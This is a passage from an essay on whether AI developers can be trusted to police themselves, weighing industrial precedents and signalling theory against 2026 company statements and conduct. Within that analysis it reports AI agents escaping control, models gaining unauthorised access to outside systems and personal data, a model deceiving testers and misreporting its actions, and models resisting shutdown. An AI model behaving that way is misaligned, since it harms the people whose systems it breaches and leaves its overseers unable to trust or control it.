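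INPO is the usual example of self-policing that works. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on over a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident and treats INPO as a powerful force for change. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following three decades. But this evidence is weaker in one way than the evidence about Responsible Care, because every operator joined INPO and there are no non-members to compare them with. Federal regulation tightened at the same time, which makes INPO's effect harder to isolate. INPO and the NRC also both missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to a thin inner liner.

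Tokyo Electric (TEPCO), Japan's largest power company, found cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel, at its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1993, 1995 and 1996. According to the company's own list, *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified*, its English-language report mentioned signs of cracks but the Japanese one didn't, and the company told the ministry nothing. *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (The Japan Times, 2002) reported that TEPCO gave the regulator a list of 29 suspect records in August 2002. *Tepco in-house probe reveals division chiefs' coverup role* (The Japan Times, 2002) reported that an in-house inquiry found managers had told General Electric's inspectors to falsify reports.

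This was a failure of honesty but may not have been one of competence, because TEPCO had since replaced or modified the equipment in 18 of the 29 cases, according to the trade journal Modern Power Systems. The journal also reported that the regulators had known for two years. They belonged to a ministry with its own stake in nuclear power, and the minister was reportedly worried, among other things, about damage to a fuel programme the government wanted.

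The company's president resigned, but the misconduct continued. TEPCO later admitted to nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002, the newspaper Dawn reported. Ten days before the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 wrecked Fukushima Daiichi, the company told the regulator that it had failed to inspect 33 pieces of equipment there, according to Eco-Business' *Power company failed to maintain safety checks*. In 2012 it admitted that it had avoided new precautions against severe accidents partly because they might make people living nearby think the existing plants were unsafe, according to Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012).

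### Boeing and the cigarette makers

Aviation has the best safety record of the four industries, and manufacturers helped to build it. In the 1950s only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 there were ten to twenty times as many flights but only four or five major accidents a year. Based on these figures from the Deepwater Horizon commission, the rate of major accidents per flight fell at least 28-fold. As part of the safety system, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let engineers on a manufacturer's payroll approve technical data on its behalf. In 2011 the commission praised this as a good example of government and industry "sharing" experts.

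Boeing was then about to launch the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Airlines wanted to avoid retraining pilots, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

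A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA knew this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegated employees who answered had perceived undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots. Boeing showed a lack of competence in designing the software and a lack of honesty in keeping quiet about it. Its decades of building safe aircraft had been good evidence of how it would behave under ordinary conditions, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave when racing a competitor.

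In January 1954, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, the main US cigarette makers took out advertisements in some 400 newspapers. They said they put people's health above every other consideration in their business, and promised to pay for research. The research body they set up together lasted over forty years and funded some respectable science, much of it on questions other than whether cigarettes kill.

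In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in the US government's civil racketeering case that the tobacco companies had known for decades that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive. She found that they had publicly denied both and used their research body to keep doubt alive, with industry lawyers choosing some of its projects. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. The companies were highly competent and had scientists who understood the danger, but they lacked honesty and goodwill. Nobody outside could prove this until lawsuits forced them to release their internal documents.

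### Where self-policing has worked

Four conditions explain most of the difference between these cases. The table lists Responsible Care as two cases because its results on pollution were so different from its results on accidents.

| Case | Does harm show quickly? | Does one firm's failure hurt the rest? | Can peers punish a member? | Is there an independent regulator behind it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
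| INPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with power to close plants | Much safer, with no comparison group |
| Responsible Care, accidents | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Partly | Fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, pollution | No | Yes | Hardly | Partly | No better, perhaps worse |
| Tokyo Electric | No | Yes | Hardly | No, the ministry had a stake | Decades of falsified records |
| 737 MAX | Only after a crash | Partly | No | Yes, but it relied on Boeing's staff | 346 deaths |
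| Tobacco | No, it takes decades | Yes | No | None for most of the period | Organised deception |

The best-supported factor is whether people can see the harm. Responsible Care applied the same code and the same weak penalties to accidents and pollution, but the code seems to have worked only for accidents, which people could see. The comparison is imperfect because accidents also cost companies more.

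Shared fate is a less reliable incentive for safety than its reputation suggests. Firms that suffer for each other's mistakes want to protect the industry's name, and they can do that by being safer or by keeping quiet. Cigarette makers worked together for decades to deceive the public. Even in the US nuclear industry, when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and damaging facts about both companies started to come out, other plant owners pressed them to settle (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). King and Lenox, writing about the chemical industry, argue that a trade association can help its members by "working to influence perception rather than the problem itself."

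Shared legal liability alone doesn't do much to make companies police each other either. In 1975 Congress made all US reactor operators liable for part of the cost of a major accident at any one of their plants. Trout notes that they didn't set up a body to police each other until after an accident four years later.

Penalties keep out firms that would join a self-regulation program only for the reputation. Without penalties, Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, expects bad firms to join for cover, members to shirk and outsiders to benefit from the better reputation without joining. Competitors have trouble penalizing each other, partly because antitrust law limits how far they can act together against one firm. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) got around this because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed it.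 King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

The regulator also has to be able to find things out for itself. The FAA had ample legal power over Boeing, but it depended on Boeing employees for some crucial facts.

### AI developers on the same four conditions

AI developers meet the condition of visible harm only for small failures, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, and the profit motive already gives them a reason to fix those. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems and so has a stake in the subject, thinks developers racing each other neglect research on rare catastrophes. A developer that skips this research may look fine for years. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Outsiders may not even learn of a failure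 that has already happened. The public heard about the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 because OpenAI disclosed it.

An accident at one AI developer could hurt the others to some extent. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to hurt all of them, through public anger and new laws. But US reactor operators barely competed with each other, so they didn't lose sales by helping a weak plant. AI developers compete for the same users, staff and investors, and some of their leaders believe that whoever builds the most powerful system first will decide the future. The public also views the developers differently. In the voter survey described earlier, Google had a positive rating and OpenAI a negative one, so an OpenAI scandal might even help Google.

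Even honest, well-meaning companies would need a body like INPO, because the risk of a mistaken release grows with the number of developers. Suppose that five companies each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This is the unilateralist's curse, and Trout uses it to argue that developers need some way to check each other's judgement.

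AI developers have no equivalent of INPO. Trout says the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the largest developers belong to, "has a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of ways to govern AI systems after their release, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios. Three of the measures it considers can't work under self-regulation because each needs a trusted outsider to vouch for the results. The low rating is partly due to the paper's definition of self-regulation, which excludes industries with an independent certifier. An industry that set one up would score better. Developers have preferred joint promises, from the voluntary White House commitments of 2023 to the White House Accord of 2026.

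AI companies are furthest from meeting the condition on regulation. An American company needs a licence to run a reactor and certification to sell an airliner, but it doesn't need a licence to train or release an AI model. The main state laws on frontier AI require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which gives officials more information but nothing like the NRC's power to close a plant.

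AI developers are in much the same position on catastrophic risk as chemical companies were on pollution. Their position on everyday product failures is closer to that of chemical companies on accidents, which was much better.

### If AI is like none of these

A language model differs in important ways from a reactor, a cigarette or a solvent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) borrows ideas from medicine and aviation but acknowledges that such comparisons are imperfect, because AI abilities change quickly and experts disagree about what a safety test should measure. INPO's inspectors knew what a well-run nuclear plant looked like, but nobody yet knows what a well-run AI laboratory looks like. This makes self-policing harder than in the older industries and should lower the estimate.

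Other differences raise the estimate. Cigarette makers denied the danger of their product, while several AI leaders have warned publicly that theirs could be disastrous. Serious oversight also doesn't always have to wait for a catastrophe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how aviation leaders championed the first federal aviation safety law in 1926 because they thought people wouldn't fly without it. But it also gives several examples where oversight did come only after a catastrophe, such as US drug approval, which became compulsory after a medicine killed over 100 people in 1937.

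Rough arithmetic shows how much the starting estimate depends on which cases are used for comparison. For voluntary schemes with no real penalties, the cases are Responsible Care's two results, the tobacco companies' research promise, and two schemes described by the Deepwater Horizon commission. One was a federal programme that let investment banks assess their own risks from 2004 until 2008, when the regulator's chairman ended it as "fundamentally flawed". The other was the power companies' voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 over a billion gallons of ash burst out of a storage site in Tennessee. Only one of the five results was a success. A raw percentage is misleading with so few cases, so statisticians usually add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a correction that goes back to the mathematician Laplace. The estimate is then 2/7, or 29%.

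Someone who thinks AI developers will behave like US nuclear operators after 1979 has one success in one case, and the same correction gives an estimate of 2/3. Someone who rejects every comparison has no cases and starts at 1/2. The last column below shows how many independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise each starting estimate to the 99.9% needed for the catastrophic decision in the earlier example.

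| Comparison group | Successes | Starting estimate | Pieces of evidence to reach 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary schemes without penalties | 1 of 5 | 29% | 12 |
| No comparable industry | 0 of 0 | 50% | 10 |
| US nuclear power with INPO | 1 of 1 | 67% | 9 |

These numbers are crude. Counting Responsible Care once, as a failure, cuts the 29% to 17%, while including more of the dull, little-studied schemes might raise it. For a decision like the spreadsheet question, where 50% is enough, the choice of comparison group determines the answer. It matters much less for a catastrophic decision, where moving from the most pessimistic row to the most optimistic reduces the evidence needed only from twelve pieces to nine. Arguing that AI is unlike anything before it may also help less than people expect, since having no comparison leaves the starting estimate at 50%.

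AI developers are in the top row because of conditions that can change. If they gave a joint body the power to grade them and a regulator the power to act on the grades, they would move towards the bottom row, even if opinions of their leaders' characters stayed the same.

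## Weighing what a company says about itself

Most of the evidence that could change someone's starting estimate comes from the companies themselves, in interviews, essays, safety reports and stock-market filings. They have obvious reasons to want to look good, but their statements can still be informative. Economists have worked out fairly exactly when a listener can learn from a speaker who has a stake in the answer.

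### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, isn't bound by it, and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that when the speaker would like the listener to act on something other than the truth, how much such statements can convey depends on how far apart the two sides' interests are.

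Suppose a developer knows how safe its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and that every score is equally likely beforehand. A regulator will set rules to suit whatever score it believes. The developer wants rules that suit a model 5 points safer than its own, but no looser, because a disaster would ruin it too. The regulator would expect the developer to add a few points to any exact score, so the developer can credibly report only broad grades. Crawford and Sobel's formulas allow at most three grades, covering roughly 0 to 13, 13 to 47, and 47 to 100. A developer with a score of 40 wants rules suited to a 45. It won't claim the top grade, because the regulator would then treat the model as a 73, which is much further from 45 than the 30 it gets by truthfully reporting the middle grade.

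The top grade is the widest, so "our model is safe" covers everything from slightly below average to perfect. If the developer wants the regulator to overrate the model by 25 points or more, it can't credibly use even two grades, and a sensible regulator ignores whatever it says. A developer's advice to its customers about which tasks its chatbot does badly is probably fairly informative, because disappointed customers leave. Its assurances about harm to strangers are probably less informative.

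### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a party can prove something about itself when its word isn't enough. In Spence's example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and the rest are worth 1, but employers can't see which applicants are able. Education teaches nothing useful, and a unit of it costs able workers 0.5 and everyone else 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to anyone with less, an able worker who gets the 1.5 units ends up with 1.25, which is better than 1. Anyone else who gets them ends up with 0.5. Only able workers therefore get the education, so employers can use it to identify them.

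Education works as a signal because its cost differs between the two groups. If a unit of education cost everyone 0.5, everyone would study and employers would learn nothing. So an expensive act by an AI company is informative only if a careless company would have found it less worthwhile.

We can quantify this with Bayes' rule. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and guesses what percentage of each kind would do certain things. The percentages here are invented.

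| What the company does | Careful companies that would do it | Careless companies that would do it | Chance that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the public about AI | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Gives no warning | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Accepts a costly delay for safety | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Refuses the delay | 70% | 95% | 42% |

A warning raises the estimate by 7 points, and its absence lowers it by 17. When most companies warn, one more warning is weak evidence, but a company's refusal to warn is stronger evidence. For a company that both warns and accepts the delay, the estimate reaches 89% if the two are independent, still far below the 99.9% required earlier for the catastrophic decision.

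### What silence means

Cheap talk concerns claims that nobody can check. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) argued that listeners should treat silence about checkable facts as bad news.

Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a developer may withhold its score but can't lie about it. If nobody published, outsiders would assume an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would publish. Outsiders would then know that the silent ones averaged 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only developers with the lowest possible score had reason to stay silent, and outsiders could treat silence as a score of 0.

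This reasoning fails if outsiders don't know whether the company has the information. Suppose half the developers never ran the test. Those that ran it and scored below about 41 can stay silent, because outsiders can't tell them from those that didn't, and the best estimate for any silent company is about 41. When OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data in 2026, the company seemingly told officials nothing for weeks (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Outsiders couldn't conclude anything from its silence because they didn't know there was anything to report.

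The argument also holds only if disclosure has few drawbacks, but publishing exactly how a model helped testers make a pathogen would be dangerous. Lying has to be impossible or heavily punished. Readers have to agree on what counts as good news, but a high score on a hacking test may attract some customers and frighten a regulator. They also have to notice what a company leaves out, but few people read a safety report looking for missing tests.

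### Goldman's tests

The public also hears AI leaders contradict each other. At the end of September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were playing down concerns about runaway AI that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had raised, according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who can't judge the subject can choose between two experts who disagree. He proposed looking at five things: the arguments each expert gives and how well they answer the other's, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert's competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

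Goldman warned that the number of people who hold a view can be misleading. If a guru's thousand followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence, so a novice should count only those who reached the view at least partly for themselves. The eight reassuring statements from one press office have the same problem.

Checking for interests doesn't settle much here, because Huang sells chips to all the developers, and Zuckerberg, Amodei and Altman each run one. It is more useful to look for informed people with less to gain, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns that it could cause human extinction. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's newsletter on AI and capitalism, cited him in 2024 as an example of someone with special insight and no vested interest.

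Goldman's most promising test for laypeople is an expert's past record, because even obscure claims sometimes become easy to check. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will come, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. A forecast of extinction can't be checked in time to be useful, but some smaller forecasts can. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei wrote of a worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. By September 2027, security researchers should have a decent idea of whether that was close.

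### Leaders who warn of catastrophe

Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Sceptics see such remarks as advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful and that the people most worried about it are the right ones to build it. Quartz described one of Amodei's essays as partly a positioning statement. The State of AI argues that for five years, talk of existential risk had unusually little downside for Anthropic, because it set the company apart as the safety-conscious laboratory and attracted staff.

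The Obsolete Newsletter made the main case against this reading in late 2024. If fear of extinction were good for business, technology executives would have been spreading it, but nearly all the leaders of the biggest firms dismissed the idea or avoided it. Elon Musk was the only head of such a firm at the time to call AI an existential risk outright. When Musk and Zuckerberg first met in 2014, Zuckerberg reportedly wanted Musk to stop alarming lawmakers. In February 2015, months before founding OpenAI, Altman said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he became more cheerful as the company approached profitability. Amodei's emphasis also became more optimistic as Anthropic grew.

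These facts are weaker evidence than they look. A warning can help advertise a company that builds models and claims to build them responsibly but do nothing for one that sells phones or chips, so silence from Apple or Nvidia doesn't show that warnings never help a company's business. A reader replied to the newsletter that Altman's path also fits someone who talked up the danger to raise money and dropped the subject once the money came. The newsletter's author largely agreed that this might have happened at least once, but guessed that Altman had believed the 2015 warning.

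Private statements are better evidence, because they don't attract customers. An employee of a leading AI company, who had discussed the concern with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings," told the newsletter's author that it was usually genuine. This is one anonymous account, but some public evidence supports it. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI do what its developers intend) at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans."

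The warnings may have hurt the companies by then. Jackson saw signs that investors were responding badly to talk of safety problems. Critics have also blamed the warnings for the public's dislike of AI. Amodei rejected that charge in August 2026, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. He said people had distrusted companies and governments for decades, and AI was only the latest case.

Most of these leaders are therefore probably sincere, which makes it less likely that they are denying a danger they know about, as cigarette makers did. Their sincerity is much weaker evidence that their companies are careful. A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and builds the technology anyway may believe that a worse company would otherwise build it first, or may simply want to win. A leader with either motive would say the same things in interviews. The 80% and 60% in the table seem about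 right for a warning of this kind.

### The slowdown calls of 2026

During the summer of 2026, the companies went from warning about the technology to asking for a way to slow it. In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car without a brake pedal, according to Quartz (2026). On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents, employees of several companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for slowing AI research done by AI.

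More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. The signatories said no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a serious disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if both cooperated.

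The argument may well be correct, but it is also convenient. A careful company would keep asking for a rule that binds everyone until it got one, and so would a careless company that wanted credit for asking. Unlike the careful company, which would welcome the rule, the careless one wants to race and would be worse off if the rule stopped it. But if it thinks its request has only a 5% chance of succeeding, its expected loss from asking is only 5% of what it would lose under the rule. A call for regulation is therefore stronger evidence that a company is careful when regulation is likely.

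The statement's wording also made it easier to sign. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi, an enthusiastic supporter, credited the number of signatures to choices such as avoiding the word "pause" and leaving the full scale of the danger unstated. The Decoder reported that the signatories didn't agree among themselves. The long list of names is good evidence that staff at rival companies want there to be a way to slow AI development, but poor evidence about when any of them would use it.

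The AI Daily Brief pointed out that individuals signed, not companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes an early copy of the list, with 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) of them anonymous. Presumably many of those expected signing to hurt them at work. Signing openly probably took more courage at Meta, where Zuckerberg plays down such fears, than at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed.

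In September the calls became more specific. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must slow down, though he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Altman and Musk agreed with him within hours. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month.

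Amodei also promised, without waiting for anyone else, that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, on the same footing as employees, so that they could check its safety measures and report incidents. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. This is close to Spence's kind of signal, because such access inconveniences a careful company but threatens one with something to hide. But until the evaluators arrive and publish something unwelcome, the promise puts almost no burden on a careless company.

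Some of the pressure came from people without AI products to sell. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing the technology. The lawmakers do better than the executives on Goldman's test for financial interest, but their alarm rested partly on incidents the companies had disclosed, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

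On 29 September President Trump said that the government wouldn't limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails". From that day, AI companies risked less by asking Washington to slow AI development, because it was less likely to agree.

### Risk warnings in Anthropic's share prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus that tells investors what could go wrong. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The section on risks is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In that section, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that resist being shut down, and said its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

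The State of AI argues that Anthropic's statements in its prospectus deserve more weight than an interview, because the company is legally liable for them. This is only partly right. Shareholders can sue over a serious risk that the company left out, but they can hardly sue over a listed risk that never materialises, so companies have reason to list every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. The prospectus is therefore good evidence that Anthropic isn't hiding a kind of risk, but poor evidence of how likely it thinks any listed risk is.

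A careless company with good lawyers would have written much the same warnings as those in the draft prospectus. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the draft gave about 80 of its 261 pages to risks, while the prospectus from SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave 38 of 277. SpaceX also sells rocket launches, so its shorter list isn't evidence that it takes AI less seriously.

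The specific admissions in a company's disclosures are more useful than their length. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, and that one of them had used a password it found to gain administrator access and look at somebody's personal information. A company would rather not publish that, so it counts in favour of honesty, but only partly, because securities law gave Anthropic strong reasons to publish it.

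Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies to what Anthropic omitted. In the draft, the company described safety work as expensive and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff, but it gave no figure for safety spending. It must have known the rough figure, and competitors would have learned little from a total, so readers should assume that the number would not have impressed them. Anthropic had given one related figure elsewhere, that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. Since the company chose what to report, this measure is more likely to be flattering than unflattering.

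The warnings don't seem to have cost Anthropic much. It raised $81.3 billion in November, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). It might have raised more without the warnings, but there is no way to check.

### OpenAI withholds Astra 6.1

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had shown more deception in tests than its predecessor and didn't always report accurately what it had done, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model also fell short on staying within what users had authorised.

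Of the acts described here, this one looks most like the costly delay in the table. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, and Jackson reports that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. The act was also at least consistent with OpenAI's pauses in training earlier that year. Jackson expected people to call it a publicity stunt. There is a precedent, as ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* recalls that OpenAI declined to release an early GPT model in 2019, saying it was too dangerous. Jackson thinks the publicity explanation is weak this time because investors had been reacting badly to safety scares.

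A better reason to discount the decision is that a careless company might have made it too. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a bad product, and business customers would soon have complained. OpenAI also kept the underlying model to build later versions on, so it lost time but not its investment. It didn't say whether it would keep testing Astra 6.1 internally. The model's predecessor stayed on sale, although Britain's AI Security Institute reported the same day that the predecessor had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The announcement was also well timed politically. The next day, OpenAI's president was at the White House as Trump praised the companies' pledge to police themselves, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

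If 60% of careful companies and 25% of careless ones would have withheld this model, someone who started at even odds that the company was careful would move to 71%. That is a substantial change, though well short of 86%. A company would give stronger evidence of care by withholding a model that its customers liked and that endangered only strangers.

Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) reported that Altman had also ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, saying that the moment was wrong "given everything happening with safety". The delay seems to put safety ahead of raising money, but his motive is hard to judge. Waiting also suits a company that expects nervous investors, and it postpones having to publish a prospectus like Anthropic's.

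### Staff who resign in protest

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in early September 2026 and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. His post drew over 115 million views. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its staff begin to own their shares after six, so he gave his up by leaving, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Most researchers who had left other companies over safety did so after years of work, presumably already owning their shares.

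Someone who didn't believe the warning would have had little reason to leave two months early. Coxon did gain fame, with a Wikipedia article within a day, and Gizmodo noted that new job options were bound to follow. But few people who quit a job can count on 115 million views. Coxon still holds OpenAI shares, which would be a reason for suspicion if the post had attacked only Anthropic, but it was harsher about OpenAI. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes its claim that many staff there had "not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes".

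Coxon's sincerity is therefore fairly clear, but a resignation is weaker evidence about the employer, because some staff at a large company will leave in alarm whatever it does. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and that in a given year each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of resigning in protest if the company is careful and a 1 in 500 chance if it is careless. The chance of at least one protest resignation is then 63% if the company is careful and 98% if it is careless. If the company was initially as likely to be careful as careless, learning of at least one protest resignation lowers the probability that it is careful from 50% to 39%. A run of resignations, or several from the same safety team, would lower it much further.

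The content of the complaint matters more than the resignation. Coxon told Axios that they had seen no case in which Anthropic compromised safety to keep up with competitors, but that they feared what the pressure to race would do later. Someone who has just denounced an employer would normally mention a broken rule if they knew of one, so this is mild evidence that Anthropic had behaved well up to then. The evidence is limited because Coxon worked on the early stage of training and had been there for only four months.

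Hubinger's reply may be the most informative statement of the episode. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. A company that wanted only to look safe would have kept its own expert from saying so a few weeks before asking investors for money. The reply is evidence of honesty at Anthropic, but it also suggests that the company cannot yet do what it is asking people to trust it to do.

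## Checking promises against the record

Outsiders can check a company's dated promises against what it did afterwards, but they had no way to check Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet. AI companies have made many promises, to the White House in 2023, to investors in private conversations, and in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document in which a developer names the abilities it treats as dangerous, explains how it tests for them, and says what it will do if a model has them.

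### How to check a promise

The first step in checking a promise is to copy out its exact words, with the date and the models it covers. The second is to decide what would count as keeping it before looking at what the company did, because someone who picks the standard afterwards can make almost any conduct look like compliance or betrayal. The last is to look for evidence and settle on one of four verdicts: kept, broken, not shown, or not yet due.

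In 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late. The delay was trivial, but the promise was precise enough that it still counts as a breach. A promise to "advance privacy" is nearly impossible to break, because doing one thing for privacy is enough to keep it. A promise to stop training if a model becomes too dangerous isn't tested until that happens, so the company deserves no credit for keeping it before then.

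A company may be keeping a promise even if there is no public evidence of it, though people often assume the promise was broken. How much the lack of evidence should lower someone's confidence depends on how likely a company that keeps the promise would be to publish evidence. Suppose someone is 70% confident that a company keeps a certain promise. If 60% of companies that keep it would publish convincing evidence, and 5% of those that don't would publish evidence that looks convincing, then finding nothing should lower that confidence to about 50%. If the promise concerns security, perhaps only 25% of the companies that keep it would publish evidence. With the 5% unchanged, finding nothing should then lower the confidence only to about 65%.

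### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to report what their models can and can't do, and to protect the weights of their unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

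In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They answered each question for all 16 companies from what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had taken the action in question.

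The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 questions), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The companies did worst on guarding model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure how well companies documented their conduct, not whether they kept their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without reporting it and scored badly. Companies have the best excuse for silence on security, because details may help a thief. But a company can disclose that it has a programme for catching disloyal employees without describing how it works, so a zero there is still a mildly bad sign.

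The scoring has other weaknesses. It gives a token effort the same point as a thorough one, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some commitments don't suit companies that mostly use other firms' models. The promises made in July also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and those made in September covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that never built such a model had, strictly speaking, promised very little.

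The study also doesn't establish that the promises changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. The Forum's members are among the largest developers and can afford staff to write safety reports, which may explain much of their lead. OpenAI's 83% is decent evidence that it was open about its practices in 2024, but it is weak evidence about the quality of those practices and no evidence about what OpenAI has done since.

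### Promises that change between versions

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, though not what it told the White House, so anyone who checks its conduct against the current text will miss any promise it has deleted. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies change their promises without pointing it out. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what they had to disclose, or what followed from a test result.

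For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn about it. Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were all by xAI, which published none. The eight accounts had 392 material changes to cover:

| How the company's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
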